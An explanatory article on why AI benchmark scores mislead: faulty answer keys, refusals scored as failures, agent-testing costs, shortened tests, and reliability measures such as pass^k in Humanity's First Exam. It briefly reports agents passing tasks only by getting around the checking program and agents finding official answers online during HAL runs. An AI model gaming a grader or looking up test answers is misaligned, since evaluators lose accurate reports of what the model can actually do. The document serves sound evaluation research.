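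| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the checking program | 4 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 21 |

A leaderboard shows 0% for all of these tasks. On one task, agents failed 33 times although the task author's solution worked, so the task may well be hard. On another, all 18 attempts failed for technical reasons before the agent had done any real work.

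Some of the 78 tasks in the first row may not be hard. For 53 of them, the researchers had only one successful run of the author's solution, and the checking program might accept that solution but reject other correct ones. At least 26 of the 125 tasks had a fault that makes the zero meaningless, and the true number could be 47 or more.

### Refusals counted as wrong answers

A model can also lose marks when a prompt is refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate programs screened each prompt for topics such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Testers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

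Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, accuracy was 93.18%, the second best of any model. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. If Fable 5 was about as accurate as the combined system on the questions it did answer, it must have refused about 40% of them.

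The same choice barely affected Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, although the model was almost unusable for some sciences.

Neither GPQA score measures what Fable 5 knows. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong. Scoring only the questions that Fable 5 answered would avoid both problems, but the blocked questions were mostly about particular sciences, so the rest are not a fair sample. The lower score is still useful to a biologist deciding whether to pay for the model, because a refusal helps them no more than a wrong answer.

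Refusals also affected HLE. Fable 5 scored 53%, the highest score recorded at the time, although it refused 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis, the company that ran the test, counted Opus 4.8's replies to those questions towards Fable 5's score.

### Finding the source of a failure

An apparent weakness may therefore come from the model, the answer key, the grader or a refusal. Refusals are the easiest to identify because they appear in the test records, though a tester may have to search for them. When Opus 4.8 took over in Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answer.

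If the model did answer, someone who knows the subject can compare its answer with the official one. If the two mean the same thing, the error is in the grading. A second language model can do much of this comparison cheaply, as it did in the studies of reworded prompts.

A wrong key is harder to detect, because an expert has to solve the problem without relying on the official answer. For an agent's task, running the author's solution is a quick first check. For exam questions, a model's stated confidence can help prioritize which ones an expert reviews. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because the model had often been confident and correct but marked wrong. Confidence is only a hint that a key is wrong, and so is agreement between models, since leading models tend to get the same questions wrong.

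A tester can attribute a failure to the model only after these checks. Repeated attempts then show whether the model fails every time or only occasionally. Testers should also run the checks on a sample of the answers marked correct, because some models appear to have memorised wrong official answers in MMLU. An audit of failures alone would miss answers wrongly marked correct.

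## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the cost of broad testing

Asking a model the same exam question ten times costs very little, but repeating an agent task is expensive because a single attempt can take dozens of steps and cost several dollars.

An agent works in a loop. A program called the scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out each command the model issues, and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step. To fix a software bug, an agent might search the code, open a file, change a line, run the tests, and try something else if they fail.

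### Why agents cost more to test

Each step needs at least one call to the model (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *EarlyEval*), so a single task uses far more text than an ordinary question. The input also grows, because the scaffold usually resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 40,000 at the fortieth, for a total of 820,000. Doubling the task to 80 steps would almost quadruple that total. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but long tasks are still disproportionately expensive.

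The agent also needs a software environment to work in, such as a set of simulated websites or a working copy of a programming project. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that interaction with the environment took about 34% of the testing time on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and 41% on τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer. On a mathematics competition, the model itself took nearly all the time.

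Test environments can also break. The research organisation Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI could not run the other 23 because of infrastructure problems.

### Nine models on nine benchmarks

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to do for agents what HELM had done for language models. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had tested at least four of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

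The HAL team made 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. HELM cost roughly $100,000 in all, but only about half a cent per query. The HAL team also had to solve practical problems that don't arise in a question-answering test. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Running its tasks one at a time could take several more weeks, so the team built software to run them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines.

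The researchers wasted some of the money on a set of airline customer-service tests, whose results they had to discard because the scaffold's worked examples included actual test items. They found the leak by having a language model search the records of the agents' actions. The same search found eight cases in which an agent had found the official answer online, and others in which agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that an accuracy score counts the same as a refusal to answer.

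### How the scaffold changes the score and the price

On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% at a cost of $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% at a cost of $1,577. Because both the models and the scaffolds differed, it is unclear how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues also found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing every model with the same scaffold would have favoured one company.

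Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold made a difference on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

Changes to the scaffold and grading can even help take a benchmark from hard to solved. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. According to the website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the best score with HAL's original scaffold was 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1, for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 77.8% for $87 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Correcting grading errors by hand raised this to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Some of the improvement came from the newer model, but the team says that Opus 4.5 also did far better with Claude Code than with the old scaffold. The earlier scores therefore reflected the scaffold and the grading as well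 as the models' abilities.

### Whether paying more bought accuracy

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and draws a line through the best accuracy available at each budget. The most expensive run was on that line in only one of the nine benchmarks, so in the other eight a cheaper run was at least as accurate.

This finding depends on prices in September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. Opus 4.1 was on the line in one of the eight benchmarks it ran when measured by cost, but in three when measured by tokens. A place on the line also doesn't mean that an agent is good. Gemini 2.0 Flash was there in seven benchmarks, probably in large part because it was so cheap.

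Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, accuracy stayed the same or fell. HAL mostly ran each configuration once, so chance could explain many of the small differences, and the higher setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is a reason to test whether extra reasoning helps on a given task, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning is generally unhelpful.

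### Prices in 2026

Shi and colleagues collected the cost of testing three newer models with one scaffold, OpenHands, as of June 2026. Each figure is for a single pass, in which the agent tries every task once:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
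| SWT-bench | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |

No model is always the cheapest. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most on SWE-bench Verified and the least on SWE-bench Multimodal, so a tester can't work out a budget from a model's price per token.

The cost of testing a model on EarthVerse, a benchmark of 405 investigations into natural disasters, varies even more. Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) put it at more than $2,500 for a frontier model and under $45 for small, fast ones. An agent takes about 17 rounds per task to find the right records, reconcile them and do the calculations. The best system got 84.65% of the individual parts right on average, but no system got at least 95% of the parts right on more than 34.81% of the tasks. The cheap models are useful for trying out the benchmark, but the expensive ones still have to be tested themselves.

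### Cheaper models and dearer tests

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year from April 2024 to November 2025. Over the same period, however, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Both can be true because they apply to different models. Suppose testing the best model cost $1,000 last year. At these rates, testing a model that matches its score would cost between $100 and $200 today. But testers mostly want to know about the newest model, which is larger and reasons for longer, and testing it would cost at least $3,000. Even if the price per token falls, the total cost can rise because the model uses many more tokens.

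These estimates come from three benchmarks, and the only one for agents had prices for just 19 models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Their direction matters more for testers, who can't save money by waiting for prices to fall because by then they would be testing an old model.

### Who can still pay

Many university groups can still afford to test one agent once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for running one agent on a selection of HAL's benchmarks. The cost becomes prohibitive when a group wants to test several models and scaffolds with enough repeats to measure reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight repeats of everything in HAL would have cost about $320,000. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, one pass costs about $9,500,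 so testing six models three times each would cost $171,000.

Those repeats are the only way to measure brittleness to repetition. Hugging Face cites results on τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks far more reliably than others.

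Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times and scoring it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and that agents coped well with technical faults but varied a lot in how they handled reworded instructions. HAL has stopped adding new models to concentrate on such measurements. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it means the leaderboard's top entries all date from 2025.

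Poorer institutions face a more basic problem with access to computing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects, five of which it discusses under capability benchmarking. None of those five documents access to computing beyond its current project, which a group would need to test new models as they appear. One team built a benchmark without outside funding, using its institution's hardware and rented computing, but its reliance on volunteers limited the scale.

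HAL also received free credits for running models from OpenAI and Google, whose models it tests. There is no sign that this affected its results, but a tester who depends on such credits has less freedom than one who can pay.

Sharing detailed results would lower the cost of broad testing. Several groups often pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier testers published only an average. *Messier* (2026) spent about $10,000 on agent tests and released the results for others to reuse. Researchers would still have to run an agent to answer questions that shared results don't cover, such as how it handles a new wording.

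### How to shorten a test

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on getting nearly the same result from less testing. Many methods choose representative questions. They use earlier models' results to group questions that the same models tended to get right, then keep one question from each group and weight it by the group's size. If a group contains 300 of 1,000 questions, the one that is kept counts for 30% of the score. tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 this way, with an error of about 2%.

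The method relies on new models resembling old ones. When a new model is much stronger than those in the table, a random sample can work as well as the method. Ling and colleagues conclude that no amount of shortening is safe for every benchmark.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. Ndzomga's method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the task's value for telling agents apart is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them solve it but only about 0.05 when 95% do. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a modest reduction compared with the factor of 100 to 200 that Perlitz and colleagues achieved on HELM.

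Cutting tasks this way preserved rankings better than scores. When Ndzomga tested agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but their score predictions became much less accurate. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a scientific programming test, had only four.

EarlyEval shortens the attempts instead of the task list. In one example, an agent made its only code change, a correct one, at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. Shi and colleagues trained two small programs on more than 21,000 past attempts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either program reaches a high enough confidence, it stops the agent and records the predicted result.

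Stopping agents early removed 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' scores changed by only 1.1 points on average and the ranking hardly changed. But the predictors learned what usually happens, so they can miss the unexpected failures that a test of brittleness should catch. For example, if the program stops an agent after a correct repair, the run counts as a success even if the agent would have gone on to break the repair.

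Adaptive selection, which HELM adopted in 2025, uses each result to choose the next item. Related methods stop the test once it is clear which model is better. They skip the most items when one model is much better, and may need almost the full benchmark when two are close. These methods also make the tester wait for each result before choosing the next item, which is a drawback when each task takes an agent many minutes and the full set could have run in parallel.

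### When a short version pays for itself

A short test costs money to build. Ling and colleagues give the total cost of using one for K evaluations as

total cost = cost of building + cost of updating + sum of the costs of the K runs.

Suppose a full pass costs $2,000 and a short one costs $200, so each short pass saves $1,800. To learn which tasks to keep, the builders first spend $20,000 on ten full passes with different agents. They recover that money on the twelfth short pass, when total savings reach $21,600. If new models make the selection out of date and an update costs $5,000, they break even on the fourteenth short pass instead.

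A company that tests its agent after every change will quickly reach twelve runs. An independent group that wants to check two new models will benefit from the short version only if someone else has already paid for it or published the results needed to build it.

### Why short tests miss rare failures

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a fraction of a benchmark large enough to show which of two agents is better may still cover the wrong groups of tasks. Ndzomga's filter also drops the tasks that nearly every agent solves, so, like HELM's adaptive testing, it can miss brittleness on those tasks.

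Even a perfectly random sample has trouble with rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of items, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 items therefore takes about 3,000 items to find. A short test of 100 items would have less than a 10% chance of showing it. Measuring how often the failure happens takes many more:

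| Failure rate | Items for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Items to measure the rate with a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |

At HAL's average price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $5,500 and 100,000 would cost $184,000. Another obstacle is that agent benchmarks rarely have 3,000 different tasks. Repeating 300 tasks ten times can reveal occasional failures on those tasks, but not failures that only other tasks would trigger.

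Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found a cheaper way to test models when their failures cluster. They turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 close variants of each. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b usually answered correctly, but about 82% of its failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

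Their method starts by sampling all the variants evenly. When it finds failures, it samples more variants with the same names or numbers, then repeats the process. Since this collects more failures than even sampling would, each one has to count for less in the final estimate. If the method picks a number ten times as often as even sampling would, a failure with that number counts as one tenth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than even sampling for an equally precise estimate, though in some cases it needed only about four times fewer.

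The extra precision distinguished models that looked the same on an ordinary test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model were both more than 99.9% accurate, but the Qwen model failed 2.4 times as often, on 0.061% of variants compared with 0.025%.

Kim and colleagues tested three small models on school mathematics and left out cases where failures were too rare to study. They also counted a model as wrong only when the most common of its several answers was wrong, which hides most one-off mistakes. Their method needs a template that can produce thousands of variants with known answers, as well as a few early failures to follow. Arithmetic problems easily meet the first condition, but agent tasks usually don't, because each can need its own files, software and checking program.

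## Humanity's First Exam and repeated easy questions

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam (HFE), whose name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, on 24 November 2026. It has 544 short prompts that most people find easy, and it measures whether a model answers them correctly every time. Unlike an agent benchmark, it is cheap to run several times.

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) has 136 families of four prompts, each made up of an original question, called the seed, and three variants. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Google ran every prompt six times. HFE can therefore detect brittleness to both near variants and repetition. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that tests both together on basic text and image tasks.

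### How Google chose the questions

People often share a new model's silliest mistakes online, and the researchers began by collecting widely shared examples from X and Reddit. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and found that questions under broad headings such as "visual perception" often mixed several skills. They then defined 23 narrower abilities and wrote new questions for each. The final exam covers 20 of them. Constraint satisfaction, which includes following instructions that go against a model's usual way of answering, has 13 families, while basic arithmetic has three.

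Each seed had to be simple, so that both the task and the mistake are easy to explain. It also had to be relatable, meaning people can solve it with common sense or ordinary perception. Finally, it had to have what the researchers call "shock value", meaning a wrong answer from a leading model looks absurd.

Kelly and colleagues publish two examples that models from several companies get wrong. The first is a picture of a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The answer is four. The second is a picture of a neon sign, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

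These questions are easy for people, but they have several steps. To answer the one about the sign, a model must find five letters, read five colours and keep them in order. A model that handles each letter correctly 99% of the time would get the whole answer right only 95% of the time.

A seed also had to draw at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four each by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The exam uses 136 of the 321 seeds that met the requirements.

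Selecting questions that models fail tends to collect ones with wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. HFE has some protection against this because, according to Faisal, at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed in the final set. But if 1% of the 544 prompts, or about five, had wrong keys, and each was in a different family, they would lower a perfect model's score on the exam's main measure by nearly 4 points.

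*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private. Withholding prompts limits contamination, but Google also makes several of the models it tested, so outsiders have to trust that its model developers don't use the private questions.

### Scoring repeated attempts

HFE uses both pass@k (at least one correct attempt) and pass^k (all attempts correct). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, traces pass@k to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code generation. Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. An airline's agent gets only one attempt at changing a customer's flight. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service test, to measure whether an agent succeeds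 every time.

A tester who has made n attempts, of which c were correct, can estimate both measures by counting the possible groups of k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Six attempts contain 15 different groups of four. If five of the six attempts were correct, only five of those groups contain no error, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

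| Correct attempts out of 6 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A model that answers every question correctly in two of four attempts scores 100% on pass@4 and 0% on pass^4. A benchmark that reports only pass@k can therefore make an erratic model look perfect.

### Sixteen answers and clustered errors

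HFE's main score, family pass^4, applies the strict measure to whole families. Kelly and colleagues say it requires success across both repeated runs and related variants. Faisal puts this at 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of four prompts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also refers to 16 correct answers in a row.

The count determines what the results mean. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chances of a perfect run are

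0.97^4 = 88.5% for four answers and 0.97^16 = 61.4% for sixteen.

The five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires sixteen correct answers. Random slips would produce about this score if only four were required, but they can't explain it with sixteen. Even at 98% accuracy, independent errors would give a score of only 72%, and the lowest of the five models scored 80.5%.

The errors must therefore be clustered, with many in a few families and none in most. At 97% accuracy, a set of 16 answers contains 0.48 errors on average. Only 14.2% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets must average about 3.4 errors each (0.48/0.142). If the errors were independent, that average would be 1.2.

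Some clustering of errors is normal, since a picture of twelve overlapping mugs is harder than a picture of three. But clustering changes what a 3% error rate means in practice. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks as its errors accumulate. At 97% accuracy with independent errors, this would happen after 23 steps. If errors cluster, a process that avoids the model's weak spots could run for much longer, while one that depends on a weak spot could fail almost immediately.

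### What the models got wrong

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter measure, family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues also report a "Family Reliability Gap", family pass@4 minus family pass^4, which ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. In the paper's main comparison of 12 models, family pass@4 was always at least 98.5%, so the gap nearly equals 100 minus family pass^4.

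With 136 families, the strict scores are not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's score could extend up to 4.5 points either way. Google calculated its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, which is sensible because results on related prompts are not independent. The lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, but a gap of a few points between two models might not be.

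The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the leading models were more accurate than a typical rater. People make careless mistakes too, and someone with that accuracy would have only a 21% chance of giving sixteen correct answers if the errors were independent. Human errors would also cluster, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, a model can fail HFE's strict standard without being less reliable than a person, though the questions it fails are embarrassing to get wrong.

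Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In 31%, the model misjudged a position, direction or path, and in 23% it miscounted objects. The exam also has more prompts with images (316) than with only text (228). After adjusting for this, a prompt with an image was about twice as likely as a text prompt to produce a wrong answer, or perhaps somewhat more.

Extra reasoning helped much less with these visual errors than with text and symbolic tasks. A model that has miscounted the letters in a word can spell the word out and check, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning may only build on the misreading.

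### How the selection affects the scores

HFE's scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because every seed had already caused at least one failure. Suppose a model always answers 9,500 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and fails the other 500 on 5% of attempts. Its overall failure rate is 0.25%. An exam made only from those 500 would show a failure rate of 5%, twenty times as high.

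The filter could also select a question by chance. If every model on the panel had a 1% chance of error on each attempt, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. Some questions selected this way would expose no particular weakness, and the next model would usually get them right. A higher score on HFE than on the original filter is therefore not good evidence that newer models have improved.

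The choice of panel, which had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, may also have favoured some companies. If models from one company share weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took the top two places on single-attempt accuracy, though they may simply be better.

Google plans to keep the exam difficult in a similar way. A contest on the data-science site Kaggle offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models fail, and anyone can enter until 15 December 2026. Like BIG-bench's open call, the contest could uncover weaknesses the researchers would not have suspected. It will also keep the exam full of unusual questions, so a low score on a future version will not mean models have become less reliable.

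### An earlier test with changed numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) had already used families of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions, and most models did worse on them than on the originals. In a separate test, adding a statement that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

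The researchers concluded that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of truly reasoning. The evidence for this was mixed. A set of 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points at 90% accuracy, so chance could produce many of the smaller differences between versions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and models might have scored higher on the original problems because those were in their training data. The irrelevant statements were stronger evidence of brittleness, because they caused much larger drops in accuracy without changing the correct answer.

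The broad conclusion has not held up well. It is hard to reconcile with recent AI results such as the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues cite. Small models have also become better at solving problems whose numbers have been changed, and one solved more than 99.9% of the variants that Kim and colleagues generated from a GSM8K problem. A test with only 50 variants would probably have missed that model's remaining errors.

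### Pictures that models almost never read correctly

The leading models solve most of HFE on any given attempt. The tasks in ActiveVision, the benchmark in *An Exam for Active Observers*, are also easy for people, but models fail them almost every time. ActiveVision appeared in July 2026, four months before HFE. Some of its tasks involve scanning a whole picture, such as counting separate fields in an aerial photograph. Others involve following a path, such as a tangled rope, or comparing details, such as finding fabric patches with the same outline.

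The researchers designed the pictures so that no short description contains the answer. A program draws a scene with random shapes and positions, so the exact answer is known, and an image model then makes the scene look like a photograph. This second step could have changed the number of objects, but people averaged 96.1%, so it can't have made many of the answers wrong.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 10.6%, but with reasoning turned off it scored 2.4%, no better than when it received the questions without the pictures. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting cost nearly 100 times as much per item and added only 8 points. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its score.

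Models undercounted, and missed a larger share in more crowded pictures. When comparing two panels, they often wrongly reported no difference. On three tasks that required listing the steps of a path in order, they usually went wrong within the first two steps. No model got a complete path right in about 270 attempts at these tasks, across 18 runs with different models and settings.

The researchers also let three agents write and run their own image-processing code. Accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, with most of the improvement on comparisons, where a program can crop and measure shapes. But shadows and textures often caused errors in the code's output, and the agents did not notice. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted a path that a person could have rejected by looking at it. Each item took an agent 12 to 15 minutes and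 cost $2.74 to $7.63, while a person needed about half a minute.

ActiveVision's pictures are artificial, and five items per task are too few to rank models on any one skill. But its 85 items together are plenty to show a gap of more than 85 points between models and people.

These results help explain HFE's visual errors. HFE's questions may be mild versions of the same problem, with pictures simple enough for a model to read correctly on most attempts.

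### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Longer tasks also show a mix of dependable and erratic results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an Anthropic Sonnet model attempted each of 87 agent tasks five times and succeeded on 19.3% of attempts. It passed 12 tasks all five times, another 12 on only some attempts, and the other 63 on none. If each attempt had an independent 19.3% chance of success, the model would pass only about one task in 3,700 all five times.

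The 12 tasks with mixed results show a lack of reliability. The 63 failed on all five attempts are more likely to show a lack of ability, although some might be faulty, and five attempts are too few to be sure. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task would still fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same method to the finances of construction companies, using 35 simulated applications for work such as payroll, invoices and bank transfers. When a task involves moving money, the agent has to stop and wait for a person's approval. It fails if it makes the payment itself, even if the payment is correct.

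Srivastava ran three open models five times on each of 40 tasks. The best agent succeeded on 67% of attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks all five times. It always completed 15 tasks and succeeded slightly less than half the time on the other 25. If its errors had been independent at the same accuracy, it would have completed only 13.5% of the tasks all five times, so its errors were clustered too.

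The results varied even though these runs used temperature zero. Srivastava attributes this to how the computers running the model process requests, and a company running the same task every week would face the same problem. A finance department could safely automate the 15 tasks if they stayed reliable in further tests. For the others, someone would have to check every result. Srivastava argues that an agent that handles 80% of invoices correctly may be worse than none, because a person must find the wrong 20%.

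With only 40 tasks, the confidence intervals for the three models overlap, and the study can't show which is best. The drop between one attempt and five is clearer, because both results come from the same agent on the same tasks.

### Reliability or ability

Kelly and colleagues interpret the HFE results mainly as evidence that models are unreliable. The top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, which suggests that they have the necessary abilities but do not use them consistently.

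How strongly the 100% supports this depends on what counts as solving a family. Faisal describes it as solving the family at least once, which could mean getting just one of the 16 answers right. The weakest model's results also suggest this reading. It scored at least 98.5% on this measure but got all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of families. If every prompt needed a correct answer, the score should have been lower, because a model that weak would probably have had some prompts it never solved.

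If one correct answer is enough to pass, lucky guesses can produce nearly perfect scores. A model with a 25% chance of guessing the number of mugs would get at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time. It could also pass while failing three of the four prompts on every attempt.

The other headline figures don't settle the question either. Astra's single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% and family pass^4 of 92.4% are almost exactly what either of these models would get:

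| | Model with missing abilities | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts it sometimes or always fails | 12 | 24 |
| Failure rate on those prompts | 100% | 50% |
| Families containing those prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Single-attempt accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Family pass^4 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

The results for individual prompts would distinguish them. If a model gets a prompt wrong on all six attempts, it probably lacks the ability or the answer key is wrong. If it gets the prompt right on three of the six, it is at least inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* shows the difference in a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Of 48 tasks in one category, the model got 54% right at least once in three attempts and 31% right every time. Of 18 tasks in another category, it got none right in any attempt.

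But inconsistent answers can also come from a weak ability. Someone with blurred vision might read a line on an eye chart correctly on some days and wrongly on others, and we would still say their eyesight is poor. Many of HFE's visual failures probably come from a weak ability too. They happen on only some attempts, but extra reasoning does little to fix them, and models fail almost completely on ActiveVision's more complicated pictures. The text failures look more like a reliability problem, since extra reasoning helps more with them.

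Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts can make an erratic model more dependable, but it doesn't help a model that consistently misses a detail the answer depends on. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote over five independent attempts raises its accuracy to 94%. If it is right only 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, the vote lowers its accuracy to about 6%.
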